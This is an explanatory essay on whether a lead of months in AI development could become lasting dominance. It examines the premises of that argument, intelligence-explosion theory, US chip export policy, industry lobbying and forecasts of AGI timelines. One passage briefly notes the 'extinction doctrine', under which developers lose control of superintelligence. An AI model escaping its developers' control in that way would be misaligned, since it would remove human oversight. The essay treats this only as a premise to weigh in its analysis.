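# How the belief that transformative AI is near shapes thinking about AI leads

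## The argument from a short lead to lasting dominance

Many officials and AI company leaders believe that whoever is ahead when AI starts to build better AI could turn a lead of a few months into lasting dominance. They usually have the United States and China in mind, though AI companies reason the same way about one another. If they are right, the next few years will settle who holds power for a very long time, and most other goals of AI policy have to give way to being first. The conclusion rests on five premises:

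1. Transformative AI is near, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.
2. AI will speed up the making of its successors.
3. Because of this speed-up, a lead of months becomes a large gap in capability.
4. The gap in capability becomes military and economic power.
5. The leader can use that power to stay ahead.

Each premise can fail on its own, and the conclusion fails with it.

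The argument's first premise is that transformative AI is near. Writers often replace "transformative AI" with a more specific milestone, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If all of this arrives in 2060, there may still be a contest for dominance, but a six-month lead in 2026 is weak evidence of who will be ahead by then.

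The speed-up would come from recursive self-improvement, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes as a loop in which AI systems find software improvements that yield more capable systems, which then find more. A developer with enough compute (the computing power for training and running AI, which comes mainly from advanced chips) could run many copies around the clock. If the loop makes progress accelerate sharply, the result is called an intelligence explosion. The same paper calls the evidence limited but suggestive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts disagree about whether automated research would speed up progress dramatically, partly because it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. If such delays dominate, AI could transform the economy while AI research continued at roughly its present pace.

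Faster research doesn't automatically widen a lead. If two developers make the same progress six months apart, the lead stays at six months, but the gap in capability grows when progress speeds up and shrinks when it slows. A lead can also be measured in compute. The follower may not have to make all this progress on its own. It can steal the leader's model, hire its staff, or use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy part of its ability cheaply. With enough copying, frontier models, the most capable of their time, could improve very quickly without any developer getting far ahead.

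A large gap in capability might bring its owner little power, because new technology can be slow to spread through firms, government and the armed forces, a process economists call diffusion. Power also depends on who holds the technology. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a set of notes for a reading group, pointed out that all the copies of an AI program could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different people might control different copies. For example, a company that sells its best model to anyone who wants it shares the model's power with its customers.

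An early lead does not guarantee lasting dominance. Many first movers never gain a first-mover advantage, which is a benefit of arriving first that later arrivals cannot fully recover. Mateusz, in a 2025 post for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed in all three to secure the political outcome it wanted. The comparison is a bit loose, since halting a rival's AI program is a narrower task than remaking a country's government, but it does show that a much stronger power can still fail to get its way.

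### What the odds come to

Someone might find every premise fairly likely and still be wrong to expect the conclusion. Suppose she gives the first premise a 70 percent chance, and each later one a 70 percent chance if all the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. With 90 percent at each step it would be about 59 percent, and with 50 percent, about 3 percent.

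These figures are only an illustration, and the assumption about the earlier premises matters a good deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Their estimates rose to 18 percent for scenarios in which AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Someone who multiplied probabilities estimated without assuming the earlier premises would make the chain look weaker than it is.

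Even so, 17 percent is well above zero, though far too low to support the claim that "the next few years decide everything". States routinely spend heavily to guard against attacks they think unlikely. If the loss would be permanent subordination to a rival, a government may feel it has to act on much smaller odds than a company or a private person would. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

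Besides the chance that the chain holds, the government needs to estimate how much its own effort would change the outcome. Suppose that an all-out program raises a country's chance of coming first from 60 to 80 percent. The program changes the outcome only if the chain holds, so it does so in about 3 percent of cases (0.17 × 0.2). A 3 percent chance of averting a disaster that large may well justify a big program, but it doesn't justify every program, because the country also bears the downsides, including any extra risk of accident or war, in many of the cases where the chain fails.

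Doubt can also be a reason for restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race to superintelligence between a frontrunner and a laggard. They race when both are confident that superintelligence is possible and neither considers catastrophe too harmful to risk. Moderate uncertainty makes pausing rational under more conditions, since racing may gain them nothing. A smaller advantage for the winner also makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. The same presumably applies to pacing, the milder policy of developing frontier AI below full speed so that safety work can keep up. So a 17 percent chance has no single policy implication. A government will hurry if it considers only the size of the possible loss, but may wait if it also considers how likely that loss is.

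### Timelines, takeoffs and kinds of advantage

The claim that a lead of months will prove decisive within the next few years depends on both a short timeline and a fast takeoff, which people often confuse. A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and most people now call it fast if it lasts months and slow if it lasts many years. Someone could expect AGI next year followed by two decades of gradual improvement, or no AGI for forty years and then very rapid improvement.

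People making this argument similarly shift between two kinds of advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a superiority large enough to achieve complete world domination. A durable advantage is one that rivals cannot overcome for many years, even if it falls well short of domination. A country that made the world's best chips for thirty years would have a durable advantage but might not dominate any other country. The five premises can support either version. The durable version is easier to believe, but it gives a government much less reason to accept extreme risks to win.

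### Where the argument comes from

The oldest part of the argument is the idea of a speed-up. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, in a passage that MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* treats as the original statement of the idea. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations. He was wrong about the timeline, but that doesn't by itself refute his view of the takeoff. In that passage, he reasons about machines and humanity in general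 and doesn't consider what happens when two rivals are both trying to build such a machine.

Bostrom took up that question in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He began with a rough equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, another set of notes for the reading group, reproduces:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At what Bostrom called the crossover, the system itself starts to supply most of the optimization power. From then on, each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next, and growth is at least exponential unless recalcitrance rises, which is a question for the growth models.

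Bostrom then compared the lag between the leading project and the next one with the duration of the takeoff. In six technology races of the Cold War, including the fission bomb, the first satellites and the intercontinental missile, he put the lags at very roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. If a takeoff lasts a week and the second project is four months behind, the first will finish its takeoff before the second begins. If a takeoff lasts thirty years, many projects will go through it at the same time and none is likely to get an overwhelming lead. With a takeoff of months or a few years, he thought either outcome was possible.

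This middle case matters most today. Bostrom used "fast" only for takeoffs of minutes, hours or days, so what people now call a fast takeoff is mostly what he called a moderate one. The modern argument about a lead of months therefore falls in the range where his reasoning gives no firm answer.

He did show how a leader could win there. Suppose a takeoff takes twelve months, nine to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and one project starts six months before its rival. When the leader finishes, the follower is six months into its own takeoff and three months short of the crossover. The lag is still six months, but the leader now has superintelligence and the follower has something a little better than a human. If the crossover instead comes at month three, with nine slower months after it, the follower is already three months past it when the leader finishes.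 The leader's advantage therefore depends on when the growth comes as well as how long the takeoff lasts. In either case the follower finishes six months later unless the leader uses the interval to stop it, so much of the argument depends on what a state or company could really do in half a year.

Some of Bostrom's early readers doubted that any project would get that far ahead. In a guest contribution to Grace's notes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with better tools will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. This is a strong objection to the idea that a small laboratory could take over the world, but a weaker one when applied to a large state. A country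 with a quarter of the world's output would need only a threefold increase to match the rest of the world, and it might be concerned with only one rival.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who has written a good deal about AI forecasts, gave a different reply in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He imagined projects that choose whether to publish their innovations, where each can use everything public plus whatever it has kept secret. If ten projects each make ten innovations a year and all but one publish them, after two years the nine have 180 innovations to work with and the secretive project has 200, though it did only a tenth of the research. The gap keeps growing, but it is still small, since the others add 90 innovations a year and could make up 20 in under three months. Kokotajlo was interested in leads of between 0.3 and 3 years, which would take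 a bigger or more productive secretive project, or more time. The argument also assumes that the others keep publishing while one project gets further ahead, and that nobody can steal its secrets.

### The modern version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the clearest recent case for the importance of months in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that if there is "a rapid intelligence explosion", "it's plausible a lead of mere months could ...", because months could separate AI at roughly human level from AI that is substantially superhuman. When he doesn't assume this very fast takeoff, he writes of a lead of one, two or three years, which he compares to the technological edge of the American-led coalition over Iraq in the Gulf War. He also expected that China would be able to steal the key algorithms or a finished model unless American companies improved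 their security soon. Such a theft would eliminate a lead of months before it could matter.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) groups statements like Aschenbrenner's under the name "dominance doctrine". In this reconstruction, the doctrine's proponents expect superintelligence within a few years. They think that once AI can do most or all AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. The leader then uses its AI to develop new weapons and defenses, which allow it to shut down every other AI program by threat or by force. Two of the paper's four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligence, so this is a reconstruction by critics, but they support it with many quotations from the people they describe.

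The argument goes further than its sources in at least one place. To support the claim that a small lead becomes insurmountable, Amadori and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that a "temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Amodei's claim is weaker, partly because he says only that this could happen. The argument also concludes too quickly that the gap can only grow. The two developers on the same path from earlier in this section both accelerate, but the time between them stays the same.

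Their paper is most useful for identifying an assumption that the five premises leave unstated, that the people who build superintelligence will be able to control it. Adherents of what they call the extinction doctrine mostly agree with the dominance doctrine about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they expect the developers to lose control, so being first would gain them nothing. Adherents of a third view, the replacement doctrine, expect AI to take over many human tasks without upsetting the military balance, which makes the contest an ordinary, if important, technological rivalry. A government that hurries because of the five premises therefore needs control as a sixth. If that premise is also given a 70 percent chance, the chance that all of them hold drops from 17 percent to about 12 percent.

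Even all six together would not show that a country should race. Mateusz separates the claim that the United States can build AI of this kind soon from two others: that it would be good for the United States to have it, and that trying to build it remains the best course once China and others have reacted. A country that is right about the technology could still misjudge the reaction and provoke a preemptive strike or a rival program that would otherwise never have existed. If it is wrong about the technology, both sides might spend years arming for a decisive victory that neither can reach, and end up in a standoff like the nuclear one.

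## How US officials and AI companies took up the argument

American officials and executives were talking about an AI race with China years before many of them came to expect AGI soon. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by the AI policy publication Transformer, dates the fear of losing that race to 2017, when China's government announced a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. A year later the secretary of defense, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the armed forces. Someone could accept both men's arguments and still expect AI to improve steadily for decades.

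The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created and former Google CEO Eric Schmidt chaired, turned this ordinary rivalry into a set of policy proposals. In its 2021 report, the commission said that China's "plans, resources and progress" should worry Americans. It called for more federal research money, a five-fold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. By the time AGI became a common subject in Washington, the commission had already proposed much of the later policy, for reasons that didn't depend on AGI. To tell whether the argument about short leads influenced a particular decision, it helps to know what reasons officials gave at the time and whether the decision would make sense without that argument.

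### The chip controls of October 2022

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration barred Nvidia, AMD and other American designers from selling their high-end AI chips to China, and restricted sales of advanced chip-making equipment. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the move a landmark in relations between the two countries. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, so these officials had formed their views on AI before most of the public was paying attention.

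Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cyber operations, became a White House adviser on AI. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, he says that a small group, including Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, arrived at the White House in 2021 already convinced that compute would decide who led in AI. Buchanan traces his own conviction largely to two events of 2020. Amodei and others, then at OpenAI, published a paper on scaling laws, which describe the regular improvement of models as developers train them with more compute. OpenAI then released GPT-3, which seemed to confirm the paper's findings. If compute drives progress, and the United States and its allies control the supply of the best chips, then chips are the obvious place to apply pressure. This reasoning assumes that AI will keep improving and will matter to national security, but not that AI will build better AI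 or that rivals will never close the gap.

Buchanan says the controls "don't need AGI assumptions". When officials justified them, they mentioned nuclear weapons and code-breaking before very powerful AI. Even the controls' broadest feature, that they cover every buyer in China, has an ordinary military explanation. Earlier rules banned sales only to military users. According to CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, American companies obeyed those rules, but resellers inside China got the chips to the armed forces, and China's policy of "military-civil fusion" made it hard to tell commercial buyers from military ones.

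Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said in a speech that September that the United States should keep "as large a lead as possible" in certain technologies. His remark is consistent with the argument about leads, but a country might want a large lead in any weapon, even one that improves slowly. He may also have been thinking about AGI. *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, a news aggregator's summary of other reporting, says he organized a Situation Room exercise in 2022 on how an AI arms race with China might go. According to the summary, the arrival of AGI was one of several possible outcomes, along with trade wars and real wars. The results are classified, and the source is weak.

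Among the officials, Jason Matheny has the career that most suggests a different motive. He had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and worked for Schmidt's commission before he joined the White House. Transformer counts him among the people behind the controls and says that the hope of reaching AGI first partly drove the policy. But his career is poor evidence of his reasons, and Transformer also reports that key members of the administration became much more worried about AGI after ChatGPT came out, when the first controls were already in force. Buchanan isn't a neutral witness either, since he helped make the policy and now does some advising for Anthropic, which supports it. Still, the reasons on the public record from 2022 are mostly military, and they are enough to explain what the administration did.

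The timing of AGI matters more to how strict the controls should be. Cutting China off from chips gives it a reason to build its own, so the US advantage is temporary. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra describes the problem as keeping hold of the technology until China can make it at home. If AGI arrives before then, even a temporary advantage could be worth a very high price. If it arrives in 2050, American companies may have given up a huge market to delay China for a few years.

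Amodei drew this conclusion openly in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. He granted that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, and called a delay of that length "almost irrelevant" because he expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) applies the same reasoning in reverse, arguing that the objections to selling China more chips depend on superintelligence being close. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* goes furthest, describing the controls as half of a single strategy to reach AGI, in which the United States limits China's compute while building up its own. That may be a fair account of what some planners came to think, but it attributes a later purpose to the October 2022 decision.

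### From ChatGPT to the diffusion rule

Transformer reports that three ideas became popular in Washington policy circles after ChatGPT: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. Together these ideas make up nearly the whole argument, and it reached people who had already settled on a policy that fit it. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China".

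Buchanan came to accept the early premises. By March 2025, he thought transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade and was trying to persuade journalists and policymakers to prepare for it, according to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*. He later told ChinaTalk that AlphaEvolve, a Google system that found a faster way to multiply matrices, was the best evidence so far of recursive self-improvement, because training AI depends heavily on that operation.

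He did not accept the strong form of the conclusion. A lead in compute "buys us time", he said, but a government gets no credit for time it wastes. His example was the tank, which the British and French invented in the First World War and the Germans used to overrun much of Europe in the Second. He saw three contests with China: to build the best models, to spread them around the world, and to put them to work in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The United States could win the first and still fall behind. Although he was one of the officials most closely associated with the turn toward AGI, he doubted that more capable AI would by itself make a country more powerful, and said that he would never advise a country to stake its whole future on superintelligence. In his interview, Chhabra likewise stressed adoption by companies and security agencies as well as chips.

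The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security consequences of trade with China, was less cautious. In its November 2024 annual report, it recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to and acquiring AGI. It defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most people call superintelligence. The Commission proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they would need.

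The AGI reasoning is explicit here, unlike in 2022, and an ordinary military rationale wouldn't explain the choice of goal. But the Commission recommended acquiring AGI without explaining why getting there first would give a lasting advantage. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also a bit odd, since that was a secret wartime military program run by the government, while the Commission proposed paying private companies to go faster at what they were already doing. The Commission can only advise, but its recommendation gave the race to AGI the backing of an official body that answers to both parties in Congress.

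The Biden administration issued the diffusion rule in January 2025, in its last days in office. The rule extended chip controls from China and a few other countries to most of the world. Close allies could still buy chips freely, but most other countries faced limits on how many advanced chips they could import. American developers also needed a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who has them has the model. The Commerce Department justified these limits mainly on the grounds that frontier models might help with weapons development, hacking and surveillance.

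Part of the rule can be explained as enforcement. As Amodei pointed out to ChinaTalk, it limited Chinese companies' ability to use chips in third countries through front companies. Limits on friendly countries with no military quarrel with the United States are harder to explain that way. They fit better with the belief that frontier AI will be a source of power in its own right and that the United States should decide where it gets built. Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell's newsletter, noted that control over chips and weights would let Washington shape what other countries do, and discussed a "bet on AGI" as a further belief behind the plan. A government might want that leverage without betting on AGI, so the rule is mixed evidence that belief in AGI shaped it, though it relies more on expectations about AGI than the 2022 controls did.

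The objections were mostly about trade. The analyst Karl Freund predicted that developers in Africa, South America and Asia might turn to Chinese chips, which were slower but available to them (Mathis, *Will Biden's AI rules keep the genie in the bottle?*). Nvidia and the European Union also complained. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in mid-May, about four months after its publication (The Cairo Review, *A Costly Illusion of Control*).

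### Anthropic's version

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, made an unusually bold version of the claim to investors. AIwire (2023), citing documents obtained by the news site TechCrunch, reports that the company was trying to raise $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion. It wrote in its pitch deck that its planned models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would then be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

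The quoted passages don't explain what would keep the leaders ahead. AI might do the research on its successors, as in the second premise, or the company with the best model might earn the most and so be able to spend the most on the next one. Amadori and colleagues quote another line from the deck, about a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". The phrase suggests self-improvement, but TechCrunch linked it to constitutional AI, a method of training a model with the help of its own judgments about its answers, which falls far short of AI taking over research. The deck also uses the plural "companies", so it predicts that others will be shut out but allows for several leaders.

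A pitch to investors is weak evidence of what a company believes, because investors hope to buy a business that nobody can catch. But the pitch's prediction is specific enough to test. In July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that a Chinese model had beaten frontier American systems on several benchmarks. This is some evidence against the prediction, but benchmarks miss a good deal, the "subsequent cycles" have barely begun, and broader measurements are needed to tell whether companies do pull away.

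Amodei's January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, is more careful and has had more influence on the policy debate. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks, apparently at a small fraction of the cost. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent, and many people concluded that the chip controls had failed. Amodei replied that the controls had become more important.

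He estimated that the cost of training a model of given quality was falling about fourfold each year. DeepSeek had come close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older, for a good deal less money, which he thought roughly fit this trend. He argued that companies spend such savings on better models, so demand for chips keeps growing. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, worth on the order of $1 billion. Smugglers might hide a trade of that size, he argued, but not one of $100 billion, so export controls could still determine whether China got the millions of chips it would need.

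The essay describes two futures. If China gets the chips, both countries will have AI of this kind, and China might still take a commanding lead because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a larger industrial base. If China doesn't get them, only the United States and its allies will have such AI, at least for a while. He says a temporary lead could become durable in this second future, but that it is unclear whether such a world would last.

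The two halves of Amodei's case for the controls depend on different premises. The worry about parity assumes that powerful AI is coming soon and that China would be better at turning it into military strength. Only the hope of a durable advantage assumes that AI will speed up its own development. Someone who rejects that assumption could still accept his case for the controls on the grounds that parity would favor China. But if China could win with equal AI because it has more factories and can concentrate its efforts, then AI alone doesn't decide who dominates, and a modest American lead might not be enough.

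The short timeline is harder to remove from Amodei's argument, which depends on China lacking chips when they matter most. He says that "well-enforced export controls are the only thing" that can keep China from getting millions of them. If that moment comes ten years later than he expects, China may be making its own chips by then. Anthropic made the same argument the next month in a statement on the Paris AI summit. It told governments that "time is short" and that democracies had to keep the lead, because AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" was possible by 2026 or 2027 and almost certain by 2030. In a 2026 paper, Anthropic sets out two scenarios for 2028 and says the US task is largely to avoid squandering its existing lead in compute.

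Amodei's goals are narrower than "dominance" might suggest. In a footnote to the essay, he says that China should share in the medical and economic benefits of AI, and that the aim is to keep it from gaining military dominance. He has also said that a lead could give the United States some time for safety work. But he hoped a lead might achieve much more than that. In his 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he describes a coalition of democracies that would scale up quickly while denying its rivals chips, then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for joining. Amadori and colleagues quote his best case, an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union fell.

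### Dominance without AGI

Donald Trump's administration kept the goal of winning the AI race but dropped much of the reasoning behind it. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day. David Sacks, a technology investor who became Trump's adviser on AI, said the president told his staff in the first week that the United States "has to win the AI race" (GovCIO Media, *White House AI Czar Outlines Industry's Role in Global AI Race*). In March 2025, Trump wrote to his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to ask how the country could secure its position as the "unrivaled world leader" in AI and other critical technologies (CNAS 2025).

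The answer came that July in the AI Action Plan, whose first line says that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. According to Transformer, the plan calls for removing regulatory barriers, building data centers faster, discouraging state laws on AI, and buying more AI for the government, especially for the Pentagon. Each measure has an ordinary economic or military rationale. Several officials behind the policy also rejected outright the premise that transformative AI is near. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

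For Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", that is, on American chips, models and software. This would also be a durable advantage, but of the kind a company has when everyone uses its operating system. It depends on customers finding it hard to switch and doesn't require an intelligence explosion. A government that wants the world to depend on American technology will also be keener to export it. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own, which is nearly the opposite of Amodei's view. The two administrations differed less on chipmaking equipment. Buchanan says the Action Plan includes the tighter equipment controls he wanted, though he complained in late 2025 that the administration hadn't yet imposed them.

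Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, gave a similar account in spring 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. He didn't mention AGI there or say how long a lead would last. According to Transformer, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in the same period that the US and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading them, so his belief in the race evidently didn't rule out talking to China.

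The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, sees little difference between the two administrations and says that under both the government has been the "chief enabler" of companies racing to AGI. This describes the effects fairly, because a company that hopes to build AGI benefits from quick data center permits whether or not the official who signs them believes in AGI.

### Sacks on why months matter

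Sacks rejected the argument's central step but kept its urgency. On August 9, 2025, he wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", in a post that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces with approval. Those narratives, he said, had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave the others far behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and different models were becoming good at different things. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) took his main point to be that the fear of one model dominating the others now looked far-fetched.

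Sacks's evidence counts against the idea that a leader had already begun to pull away. If a company had been able to use its lead to progress faster, its rivals should have stopped overtaking it. The evidence is less useful for predicting the future, as Sacks admitted when he wrote that "this could change". He also pointed out that AI still couldn't set its own objectives and that people had to prompt it carefully and check its work. The argument about short leads concerns what happens after those limits disappear. And his five leading companies were all American, so their close contest is little evidence of how far apart the United States and China are.

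In June 2025, Sacks put China "maybe" three to six months behind the United States and warned against overregulation, according to CIO Dive. In January 2026, he told an audience at Davos that American pessimism about AI was a "self-inflicted injury", Fortune (2026) reported. In June 2026, after he had left the post of AI czar, he argued on television against a regulator that would approve AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he said, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. "So really, every month counts." Trump had just signed an order setting up a voluntary arrangement for companies to show the government certain advanced models before release. The next month, when the Chinese model Kimi K3 topped one leaderboard, Sacks called it concerning and again warned that the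 United States could lose the AI race.

If his figures are right, the American lead grew over that year, yet his advice stayed the same. This may be consistent, since any lead short enough to lose might be a reason to hurry. But it is hard to see why each month should matter so much unless self-improvement will widen the gap. By his estimate, regulation that delayed American companies by three months would still leave them three to six months ahead.

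Sacks's own 2025 post weakens one reply he could make, that the months matter commercially because customers who adopt Chinese models will build their businesses around them and won't come back. He said in the post that open models, which anyone can download and run, offered 80 to 90 percent of the capability for 10 to 20 percent of the cost, and that many customers would find this attractive. Customers who leave the frontier companies that readily may leave their next supplier too. He may be right about regulation for other reasons, but "every month counts" relies on an argument he had rejected.

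### Who gains from talk of a race

Transformer's investigation makes the broader accusation that technology companies have used the race with China to win government money and avoid regulation. Its author drew on a then-forthcoming paper she wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies the risks of AI, and two others. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told her it is an "open secret" in Washington that people can get almost anything done by attaching the word China to it.

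There is fairly direct evidence that AI companies and investors used the argument to oppose regulation. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 a Meta-funded group ran advertisements about the race while its chief executive attacked state laws on AI. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, a founder of OpenAI, then launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to back candidates friendly to AI and oppose policies that would help China gain superiority.

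Transformer reports that two defense suppliers, Palantir and Scale AI, pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In those years Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale won a deal worth $249 million. Both companies benefited, but the figures don't show that their lobbying caused the increase in spending, which might have happened anyway as the technology improved.

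The most telling example may be OpenAI's submission to the government on the Action Plan, which mentions China more than 30 times and cites it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Anthropic concluded from the same race that chip controls should be tighter, while Nvidia wanted to "win" by selling chips abroad. Since each company could use the race to support what it already wanted, the race probably had little influence on what they asked for.

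None of this refutes the argument. A company can profit from a claim that happens to be true, and Transformer grants that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns. Good wrote about an intelligence explosion in 1965, when he had no AI company to promote. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his essay, and by Transformer's account it now manages over $1.5 billion. But someone who truly expected AGI by 2027 would also want to invest in chips and power. Doubt about AGI can be profitable too, since Nvidia can sell more chips to China if officials think AGI is distant. Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has also supported several of the institutions that spread the worry about AGI in Washington, as the article discloses.

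Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the race toward decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". Yet Amadori and colleagues quote an earlier paper in which he finds it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader hold its advantage indefinitely. His stronger objection concerns China, whose main plan for AI, Transformer reports, doesn't mention AGI and is chiefly about spreading the technology through the economy. This objection can be tested against evidence, and it is equally relevant whatever motives American companies have.

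A speaker's motives matter most when outsiders can't check the claim. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. Few people could have checked the claim about China, and Altman had an obvious reason to make it. One of the officials later concluded that it "was just being used as a sales pitch".

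## How near transformative AI is thought to be

Forecasts of very capable AI range from 2027 to the middle of the century. The argument about short leads depends on such AI arriving near the early end of that range. The dates differ because forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving and because they are predicting different things.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that Kokotajlo directs. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis predicts AGI by 2028* in Tom's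 Guide.

Surveys of larger groups, such as AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers and the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) survey of a panel of experts, give later dates. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, gives dates in between. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares the FRI panel's definition of AGI with those of other forecasters.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
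| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65 percent chance before 2028 |
| OpenAI | An AI researcher that can make progress on deep learning and alignment | Target of March 2028 |
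| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 (median) |
| FRI's expert panel, spring 2026 | AI that beats a top-tenth professional at 90 percent of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | 2050 (median, if it arrives before 2100) |

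### How much the definitions explain

The AI Futures Project's best-known milestone is the automated coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A single company could reach that point before most of the public knew about it. FRI's panel had to predict something much broader, AI that does nearly all desk work at a tolerable price.

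Metaculus users, forecasting at the same time, put the two kinds of general AI about four years apart, which gives a rough idea of how much a definition can matter. Some forecasts don't define general AI at all. The investor Nathan Benaich ended his *State of AI Report 2026* with the prediction "AGI 2027", and Lee points out that nobody will know how to grade it. Benaich grades his own predictions every year, and of his ten for the past year, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

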